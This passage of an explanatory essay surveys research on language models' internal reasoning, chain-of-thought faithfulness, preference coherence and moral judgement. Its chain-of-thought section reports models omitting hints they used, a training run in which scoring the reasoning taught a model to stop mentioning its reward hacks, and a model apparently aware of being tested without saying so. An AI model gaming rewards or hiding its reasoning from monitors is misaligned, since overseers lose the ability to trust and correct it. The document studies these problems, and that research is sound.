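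In language tasks, the model also separates an operation, such as finding an opposite, from the word it applies to. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English question, the model gave a synonym in each language. When they instead replaced the features for size with those for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot". These results are hard to explain if the model has memorised a separate answer for every combination of question and language. However, the change from opposites to synonyms required activations about six times as strong as normal.

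### Steps inside newer models

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which tests for internal steps in Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5. Their method finds a direction in the model's activations for each token in the vocabulary. Strengthening a token's direction makes the model more likely to write that token at some point, on average across many texts. Researchers can use these directions to list words the model is ready to use, even if it never writes them.

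In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the list at intermediate layers but not in the question or the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They ran the same kind of test on 50 questions that required two facts. The swap produced the answer they predicted in 54% of cases for Haiku and 70% for both Sonnet and Opus.

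The direction for "spider" might contain some information about the number 8, in which case swapping it would replace the answer directly. To check, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate word with swapping the answer. Swapping the intermediate word had its effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model used that word to work out the answer.

Opus also computed more than one intermediate result before writing anything. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order as the computation moved through the layers. Interventions confirmed that the model used the results in this order. The same approach reproduced the earlier finding about rhyme. Replacing a planned "fight" with "light" made the model write "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

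Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether different operations could use the same representation. They swapped the model's representation of "France" for that of "China" in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered each question about China. Across 192 similar tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked 76 times, or 101 times when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers differently, or the method may not find the right directions for them, so the failures do not show that the model lacks a general procedure.

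The researchers call these representations a workspace, after a theory that the human brain makes some information widely available for reasoning and report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates this with the contrast between deliberately planning to go shopping and adjusting one's posture without noticing. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), discussed the results with Lindsey before publication, and the team revised its report partly in response to their questions. The comparison concerns how a model uses information, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

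The team also found that the model does not use the workspace for everything. In one experiment, they gave it a Spanish passage with a question or instruction, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" only in the activations for the words of the question or instruction. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently represented the language in more than one form, and the task affected which one it used.

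Removing much of the workspace also harmed some abilities more than others. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still write fluent text, judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Such tests may therefore be poor measures of a model's ability to combine facts. Performance on school mathematics fell less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This fits the theory that a transformer can store intermediate results in the text it writes.

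### Where the steps fail to connect

A model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes failures with unfamiliar second steps to a mismatch between the layers that represent information and those that reason with it. This could happen if, for example, a model identified Texas only in a layer after those that could have supplied its capital. A general procedure that works only when the facts are in the right layers is less reliable than a computer program that can look up any stored fact at any time.

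The steps may not happen in order even when the answer is right. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes evidence that different layers perform different stages, even for single-fact questions. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that information about earlier and later steps can be present together across the layers. It proposes that models recall several related things with different probabilities and then extract what the question requires. In the Dallas example, a model might begin to recall both Texas and Austin, with each making the other more likely, which would combine something like association with something like inference.

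The Dallas and spider results therefore support a mixed account. Kambhampati could reasonably describe recalling each fact as retrieval. But when researchers change the intermediate fact, the model gives a new answer that fits it, so it combines the facts more systematically than it would by choosing a familiar continuation. Similarly, the model has memorised the sum of 6 and 9 but can use it in a citation as well as in arithmetic. A collection of narrow rules can carry out a general procedure if the model can combine them correctly in new cases.

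Researchers do not know how common such procedures are in deployed models. Lindsey and colleagues chose to report cases that their method could explain, and even in the larger tests by Gurnee and colleagues, many interventions did not produce the predicted answer. Most of these cases also have only two or three steps and one correct answer. None shows a model weighing a promise against an emergency, which would require it to represent both and let their relative importance affect its advice.

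## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A reasoning model may write several pages before it answers, and readers can easily take those pages for a record of how it reached the answer. For example, if a user asks what day it will be 100 days after a Tuesday, the model might write that 14 weeks make 98 days, which leaves 2 days, so the answer is Thursday.

Researchers can test whether writing the steps improves the answer by making the model answer immediately and seeing whether it gets the day wrong more often. They can test whether the answer depends on the content of the steps by changing "2 days are left over" to "3 days are left over" and seeing whether the model answers Friday. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it correctly reports what produced the answer, which is harder to establish. Suppose the user's message also included the note "the answer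 key has Thursday", and that without this note the model would have miscounted and written that 3 days were left over. Then writing the steps may have helped and the answer did depend on them, but the text leaves out the note, which was one of the causes.

Writing out steps makes models more accurate on many problems. Researchers disagree about how much the answer depends on what the steps say, and whether the steps accurately show how the model reached it.

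### Hints that the text leaves out

In a hint study, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a planted hint. If the model changes its answer to the one in the hint, the hint was probably a cause, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this method on models without reasoning training. In one version, the right answer to every example in the prompt was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Hints like these lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. The models justified the wrong answers in their explanations and hardly ever mentioned the hint.

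In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often reasoning models mention a hint they have used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Despite these rates, the rest of the text may still have affected the answer. A hint can settle a close decision even when the model also works through the question, and people often fail to notice that a leading question has influenced them. But anyone who read these chains to learn why the model chose its answer would usually have missed an important reason.

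The rates also depend on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones, across 445 logic puzzles. One possible reason is that a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working, which gives the model something to comment on. Failing to mention a helpful hint matters less if the model would have reached the same answer without it. *Lie to Me* also cites Chua and Evans, who found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though they tested only one kind of hint.

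Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without hints, by checking whether models contradicted themselves. For example, a model might answer yes both to "Is the Rhine longer than the Elbe?" and to "Is the Elbe longer than the Rhine?", with a different argument each time. At least one answer must be wrong, and if this happens regularly, something other than the stated arguments, such as a tendency to say yes, is probably influencing the answers. They found such cases, and although reasoning models did better, they were still not entirely faithful.

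All these studies infer the causes of an answer from what the model writes under different conditions. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a warning by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works internally. The warning matters most when a model passes, because a model that mentions every hint may still leave out causes that the researchers didn't plant. The evidence is stronger when a model fails, because the researchers added the hint themselves and saw the answer change. In the addition case from the previous section, Claude described carrying the 1 but had used two parallel routes. That is one of the few cases where researchers could compare an explanation with the computation itself.

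### Irrelevant steps and rows of dots

In 2025 experiments, Kambhampati's group tested whether the content of the steps matters by replacing the correct steps in a model's training examples with incorrect or irrelevant ones. The model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Quanta Magazine reports that the group also found that a model trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones and still gave the right solution.

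The experiment shows that a model can learn to give right answers after writing text unrelated to the problem, but not that a model trained on relevant steps ignores them. A model whose training examples never contained relevant steps had to learn to find the answer some other way. The equation solver that Nadgir and colleagues trained on relevant steps, for example, did follow the written steps, even when they inserted an equation from another problem.

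Pfau, Merrill and Bowman of New York University showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that models can sometimes use dots in place of written reasoning. Wei and colleagues had found in 2022 that dots did not help. The results differ partly because only Pfau and colleagues trained their models with dots.

Whether dots help also depends on the problem. Each dot gives the model another position at which to compute, but doesn't record an intermediate result. Dots could therefore help a model check whether any three numbers in a long list add up to zero, because the model can test different combinations in parallel at different positions. They should not help it follow a long series of rearrangements of five objects, because each result depends on the one before.

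Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought at all. If the reward depends only on the final answer, faithful and unfaithful chains that lead to the same answer get the same reward. Training could still produce faithful text if writing down the real intermediate results were the easiest way to get the answer right, but the reward doesn't require it.

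### How much each step matters

A chain of thought can contain both steps that affect the answer and steps that do not. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to tell them apart. They slightly changed the numbers in one step and asked the model for its answer straight after that step. They then measured how much this changed the probability of the answer the model had given after its full, unaltered chain.

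They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step was needed, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too, to see whether the step could lead to the answer without their support. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

$$\text{score}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\right)$$

In the example about the days, suppose changing "2 days are left over" lowers the probability of "Thursday" by 0.6 when the earlier steps are intact and by 0.4 when they are not. The step's score would be 0.5. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote were decorative by this measure, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

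Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but in some the model seemed to check its work. In one test, the researchers altered the earlier working and left a correct check in place. The model sometimes ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. They then found a direction in the activations that separated high-scoring steps from decorative ones, and strengthened it while the model processed the check. At best, this corrected about 51% of such answers. Whether a model uses a step therefore depends on its activations, which a reader of the text cannot see.

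The percentages probably overstate how much of the text is useless. The researchers ask for the answer straight after each step, so an early step can score close to zero even if the solution depends on it. Changing the first line of a long calculation may hardly affect the answer at that point, because the model cannot yet give the right answer with or without the change. Later steps did tend to score higher. Zhao and colleagues describe their measure as approximate and say that it may miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

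They also removed steps altogether. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when high-scoring steps were removed. This does not fully answer the objection, because the model wrote the remaining steps with the deleted ones in its context. The remaining steps may be enough to give the answer even if the model could not have written them without the deleted ones.

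A further experiment avoids this problem. After training on 300 shortened chains, a smaller Nemotron model wrote an average of 488 tokens per problem instead of 732 and was still right 88% of the time. (Zhao and colleagues call this a 66% reduction, but 488 is about 67% of 732, so the reduction was about a third.) A suitably trained model therefore didn't need at least that third of the text.

### The text as a whiteboard

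In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) propose that chains of thought store the state of a computation, which would explain how they can improve answers yet often be unfaithful. They compare the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory is wiped every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board, think, and add one word. The board has to hold whatever the person will need next, but it doesn't have to show the thinking that led to each word, and the person might use abbreviations that only they understand.

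Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones. To get 42, a program computes

$$1\times14 + 1\times5 + 2\times2 + 5\times1 + 14\times1 = 42$$

The program needs the earlier numbers to continue, so changing one of them would change the result. But few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of 42, because the list leaves out the rule. Another program might add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 from every number it reads. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and anyone who took those numbers at face value would misunderstand the calculation.

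The account explains how an answcan depend on a text that is not a faithful explanation. It is hard to dispute that the text leaves information out, since a single token cannot record everything the network computed to choose it. But the whiteboard comparison exaggerates how much information the model loses between tokens. When the model produces a token, it can use activations from earlier positions, which can hold a planned rhyme for a whole line before the model writes it. Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute everything in these activations from the text. But a reader cannot recover them from the text, so their use makes the written record even less complete.

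The suggestion that models use words in a private sense needs more evidence. Levy and colleagues themselves consider the opposite possibility, that pretraining on ordinary language inclines models to use words with their usual meanings. The equation solver, for example, treated an inserted equation as an equation. Something in training would have to push a model that has learned from trillions of words of ordinary text to develop a private code, and it isn't obvious that rewarding correct answers would do so.

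Levy and colleagues also state as a general fact that the written reasoning does not faithfully explain how the model reached its answer. The studies they cite support only the weaker claim that this reasoning is often incomplete and sometimes misleading. How much it leaves out seems to depend on the task.

### When the question is hard

A comparison of easy and hard questions provides the clearest evidence that chains of thought can be informative. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Reasoning Theater*, using two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The easier questions came from a corrected version of the MMLU benchmark and mostly required recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

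At each stage of a chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe read it from the model's activations.
- They cut the chain short and made the model answer at once.
- A second language model read only the text so far and named the answer if the text indicated one.

If the probe could predict the answer long before the second model could, the text did not show how far the model writing it had got. This often happened on MMLU, where the probe was highly accurate from the start while the model kept writing as if the question were still open. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe's accuracy started much lower and rose gradually as the model wrote more.

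The researchers summarised the difference by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the second model's accuracy rose. A value near zero means the two accuracies rose together, so with each new piece of text the model moved closer to its answer about as fast as a reader could follow.

| Model | Easier questions (MMLU) | Harder questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
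| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

GPT-OSS still had a considerable gap on the hard questions, so difficulty alone does not guarantee that the written reasoning is informative. Difficulty also depends on the model. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probe predicted the answers to MMLU questions less accurately at the start, which suggests that these models needed the written steps for questions that the largest version could answer from memory.

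Even when a probe can predict the answer early, the model may still have good reason to check it in the later text. On the easier questions, though, checking seldom changed the answer. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU with similar accuracy, compared with up to 30% on the harder GPQA-Diamond.

Passages in which a model backtracked or seemed to suddenly realise something appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. This counts against the idea that such passages are mere imitation. The evidence was inconsistent on whether the passage and the shift happened at the same point, so "wait" may not mark the moment when the model changed course.

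These findings fit the theory that a transformer must write intermediate results when a problem needs more consecutive steps than one pass allows. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) make a related claim in the title of *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. If a model has to write out the steps to do a task, hiding them from someone who reads the text is harder.

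However, a hard question forces a model to write out its working but not everything else that influences its answer. Using a hint takes no extra steps, so the model can leave it out however hard the question is. Chen and colleagues found that both of their models mentioned hints less often on GPQA than on the easier MMLU. A chain of thought on a hard question can therefore contain calculations that the answer depends on and still omit why the model favoured that answer.

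To give advice about the broken promise, a model has to compare a lift to hospital with help moving house. This takes few steps, so a large model can probably settle on its advice in a single pass. Its chain of thought may discuss both obligations at length, but the advice doesn't have to depend on that discussion.

### What newer models leave unwritten

As models improve, they can solve more problems without writing out the steps. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought. He added that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A newer model may not need to write out its working on a problem where an older one did, so results from DeepSeek-R1 may overstate how transparent the newest models are.

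Models can leave out information about their situation as well as about the problem. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated its activations into English and found cases where the model appeared to represent that it was being tested but did not mention this in its text.

Training can also make a chain of thought less faithful. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In one training run, the scoring had access to the model's chain of thought, so what the model wrote there could affect its score. Google looked for signs of reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly.

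During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the chains of thought, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. Anyone who monitored only the chains of thought would have thought hacking was declining. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the chain of thought, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning.

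This was one small run with a model that was not part of any product, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the comparison run makes it likely that scoring the text caused the model to stop mentioning its hacks. If the scoring marks down text that mentions a hack, the model could avoid the penalty by leaving out the incriminating words just as well as by behaving properly, and leaving them out may be easier to learn.

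Outside researchers can rarely check how faithful the leading commercial models' written reasoning is, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought. A summary of the reasoning can leave out a hint that the original mentioned, or make a confused original look orderly. Zhao and colleagues and Boppana and colleagues therefore worked with open models, whose text and activations anyone can inspect and change.

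Companies sometimes make exceptions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 with visible reasoning for ten business days before the model's release, to assess its ability to do AI research. Outsiders can run a hint study with visible reasoning alone, but they would also need the model's activations to repeat the experiments with probes.

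## Do models weigh the merits of options when they choose?

People also ask language models to make ordinary choices, such as which flat to rent or which loan to take. These choices often have no single correct answer, so researchers cannot use accuracy to tell how a model made them. They need a definition of weighing that they can test against the choices a model makes.

Decision researchers often describe weighing as a sum. Each option has attributes, such as a flat's size and ceiling height, and the person choosing gives each attribute a weight. The value of option $o$ is

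$$V(o) = \sum_i w_i\, o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's score on attribute $i$, here from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is the weight of that attribute. The option with the larger value wins. Suppose a buyer gives size a weight of +60 and ceiling height a weight of −30, because high rooms are hard to heat.

| Flat | Size | Ceiling height | Weighted sum | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 60 × 0.8 − 30 × 0.9 | 21 |
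| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 60 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.1 | 27 |

The buyer chooses B. Flat A gains 18 points from its extra size but loses 24 because of its higher ceilings.

### Learning weights from examples

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could learn to choose in this way. They invented 100 characters, who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The examples showed the options and the choice but not the weights.

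The models then made 50 new choices for each character. The researchers used logistic regression, a statistical method, to estimate the weights that best explained these choices. The estimates closely tracked the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models could not have inferred these weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer small flats as large ones.

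In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The answers correlated with the weights estimated from the models' choices at 0.54 and 0.50. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had never taught, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

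The models could not have worked out the weights by rereading their own choices, because they made choices and reported weights in separate conversations. General knowledge of what people like does not explain the reports either. When asked the same questions, the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, gave answers that hardly correlated with the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01).

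Plunkett and colleagues still do not claim that the models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices may have separately taught the model to choose as Macbeth would and to describe his preferences correctly. The description would then be accurate without depending on the process behind the choice. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) likewise notes that a model could be retrieving a stored fact about its preferences instead of monitoring its decision.

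Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the training on open models to examine the components involved. The largest, Qwen3-32B, learned to follow the intended weights before it learned to report accurately how it chose. At an early stage, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After more training on choices alone, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

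They then compared 32 pairs of models that all chose well, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. In the accurate reporters, the components that mattered for choosing overlapped more with those that mattered for reporting. The researchers also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of their behaviour.

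This is evidence that some accurate reports share a cause with the choices they describe, which counts against causal bypassing in those cases. However, the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlapped, so the measure distinguishes groups better than individual models. Atkinson and colleagues also studied only simple preferences that they had designed.

### A formula that fits is not a process

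Even perfectly accurate reports would not show that a model adds up weighted attributes. The psychologist Paul Hoffman made this point about people in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960). One judge rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each, and a weighted sum of that information correlated with the ratings at 0.948. Hoffman warned that even perfect prediction would not reveal the judge's mental process, because different formulas can give the same results. For positive numbers, for instance, $\sqrt{X^2+Y^2+2XY}$ always equals $X+Y$.

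Hoffman compared the formula to a chemist's description of a mineral. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures, which the chemical formula doesn't show. Mineralogists call one such form a paramorph of the other, so he called his formulas "paramorphic" representations of judgement.

The choice between flats has the same problem. One system might work out a total for each flat and compare 21 with 27. Another might compare the flats one attribute at a time and never value either of them as a whole:

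$$60\,(0.8-0.5) - 30\,(0.9-0.1) = 18 - 24 = -6$$

The negative result favours B, and the two systems would agree on every pair of flats. A system that copied the most similar of Macbeth's 50 example choices would sometimes disagree with both. But weights estimated from its choices could still correlate well with the intended ones, because the examples it copied followed those weights. Plunkett and colleagues' correlations therefore do not rule out this kind of approximate retrieval.

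Weighted sums can also predict well when their weights are wrong. Robyn Dawes's *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* gives an example in which an equally weighted sum of students' test scores, grades and college selectivity correlated at 0.48 with their teachers' later ratings of them, while the admissions committee's judgements correlated at only 0.19. A weighted sum may also fit well when the real process is more complicated. Earlier researchers had failed to detect anything more complex than a weighted sum in a set of clinicians' diagnoses, but *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* reanalysed the diagnoses and found that non-linear models fitted better.

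Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, measured how well a weighted sum of attributes fit models' choices and also changed the information available to the models. Models from four families chose between options such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other attributes. Neither option was better on everything. A weighted sum fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, and giving every attribute the same weight made the predictions noticeably worse.

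The models also named one attribute as having mattered most, and 61% of the time it was the one identified by the fitted sum. Some of the mismatches were close calls between two attributes. In 314 mismatches, the researchers removed each attribute in turn. Removing the one identified by the fitted sum changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the one the model had named.

In these cases, the formula described what the choice depended on more accurately than the model's own explanation did. The models evidently used the attributes and gave some more influence than others, which counts as weighing by the loosest definition. Determining whether they combine the attributes into a value for each option would require examining their activations.

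### Looking for a value inside the model

If a model evaluates each option, some of its activations should represent how good that option is. These activations should change when the option's merits or the model's priorities change, and altering them should change which option the model chooses.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found activations of this kind in Gemma-3-27B. They repeatedly asked the model to choose between two tasks, such as a maths problem and a piece of fiction, and calculated a score for each task from its choices. A probe trained on the model's activations then predicted the scores of new tasks, with a correlation of about 0.87. It predicted them better than a probe trained on another system's representation of the task's text, so its predictions probably depended on more than the topic.

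The researchers then took the direction that the probe had found, added it to the activations for one task's words, and subtracted it from the activations for the other task's words. At the strongest settings, this moved the probability of choosing a task from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

The probe's scores also changed with the model's priorities. Adding "you adore cheese" to the prompt raised the scores of tasks about cheese, and the changes in score closely matched the changes in the model's choices. This resembles giving one attribute more weight. When a prompt gave the model an "evil" persona, the probe scored harmful responses above harmless ones, reversing its usual order. The value that the probe measures therefore depends partly on the character the model is playing.

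The result carried over only partly to a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe predicted preferences even better, but the same kind of intervention did not control choices. *The Value Axis* (2026) reports a similar gap. Training a model to prefer certain words raised their value along an internal direction, but increasing an option's value in the user's prompt did not make the model pick it more often. Either the choices did not depend on these representations, or the researchers intervened in the wrong place.

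Even if researchers could fully control a model's choice by changing its activations, that would not prove the model chose based on the options' merits. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studied how models pick a number when several answers are equally valid. Increasing a single activation changed one answer from 17 to 15. Neither number was better, so the activation could not have represented an advantage of one over the other.

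Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, gave models a choice between two meaningless "zones". They attached to one zone an activation pattern associated with good or bad states, then switched the intervention off and let the model choose. The pattern affected later choices in seven open models, even when the visible text was identical. The effect was almost absent in a base model and appeared during training on preferences, which suggests that post-training helps connect such patterns with choice. But the zones had no attributes to compare, so the experiment shows how a value can influence a choice, not how a model arrives at that value.

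A more direct test would change the model's internal value for a single attribute. Suppose researchers found the activations that represent the size of flat A and raised them from the equivalent of 0.8 to 0.95. If the model computes a weighted total, the total represented in its activations should rise from 21 to 30, and the choice should switch from B to A. None of these studies ran such a test.

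### Coherent preferences

If a model gives every option a value and chooses the highest, its choices should also fit together. A model that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should prefer tea to juice. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this kind of coherence in 23 models. They used 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which of two outcomes the model preferred. They then fitted a value to each outcome, allowing for some randomness:

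$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is an outcome's average value, $\sigma^2$ is its variance (how much that value varies), and $\Phi$ converts the gap between two outcomes into a probability. If $x$ averages 1, $y$ averages 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of sets. The largest models also gave their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". Some of the values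 were disturbing, and GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Coherence is limited evidence of weighing, because a model that had memorised a ranking of all 500 outcomes would never contradict itself and yet would weigh nothing. The researchers also averaged the answers for each pair over both orders of presentation, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. This is a sensible way to remove order bias, but it can make the fitted values more consistent than the individual answers.

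A model's answer can depend heavily on how the question is presented. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent rewording raised the share of responses choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term benefits. Describing the scenario differently moved some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points but hardly affected other models.

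Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the preferences stay the same when the task changes. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices, either with no context or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of outcome categories held, but rankings within categories often changed. The exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size could turn a rate of ten lives for one into about 25 for one, or about four for one. Rewording the question had a much smaller effect than changing the task.

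A change of context can be a good reason to change priorities, since a school essay and a video script have different audiences. But the choice of format doesn't affect how much a life is worth. The exchange rates therefore describe a model's choices in a particular setting, and Mazeika and colleagues' figure for GPT-4o does not show that the model places a fixed value on lives.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences, with fitted values that predicted about 94% of new choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was one the model had ranked either high or low.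 Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better entries, since those written after an explicit instruction to make an effort won 76.8%. The models wrote worse entries when the named outcome was plainly harmful than when no outcome was named.

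This undermines the inference from consistent choices to the claim that a model has goals it will pursue in other tasks. The models may still have weighed the outcomes when they chose between them, since a conscientious translator might do equally good work whichever charity received the prize, even if they preferred one.

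## Do models weigh moral considerations?

The philosopher Joshua May says recent studies found that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the Ethicist column in the New York Times. May thinks plausible advice is not enough to establish moral expertise. In a paper published in Nature in February 2026, Haas, May and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site, performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations.

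A model that recommends driving the stranger to hospital performs well, but it is competent only if the stranger's need and the promise to the brother led to the recommendation, rather than, for example, the word "hospital".

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, divide moral reasoning into four abilities, which the same example can illustrate:

1. Noticing the relevant facts, such as that the stranger is bleeding and the brother expects help tonight.
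2. Turning facts into considerations. The bleeding is a reason to help, and the brother's reliance on the promise is a reason to keep it.
3. Weighing considerations that conflict.
4. Reaching a judgement that fits the weighing.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) points out that existing evaluations focus on whether models match human moral judgements. A system could do this purely by prediction. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares such a system to one that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions. The mathematics predictor would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, so its perfect predictions would not show that it could do mathematics.

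Haas and colleagues propose changing one detail of a case at a time to test whether a model responds only to details that matter morally. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party, so a competent model would judge the lie differently if that detail were added. It would not change its judgment if only the day of the week were different.

### Labels and points of view

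The order and labels of the options should not affect a moral judgement. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, using 50,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. In one, the car can either kill three elderly people who are crossing on a red light or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers. The model had to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2".

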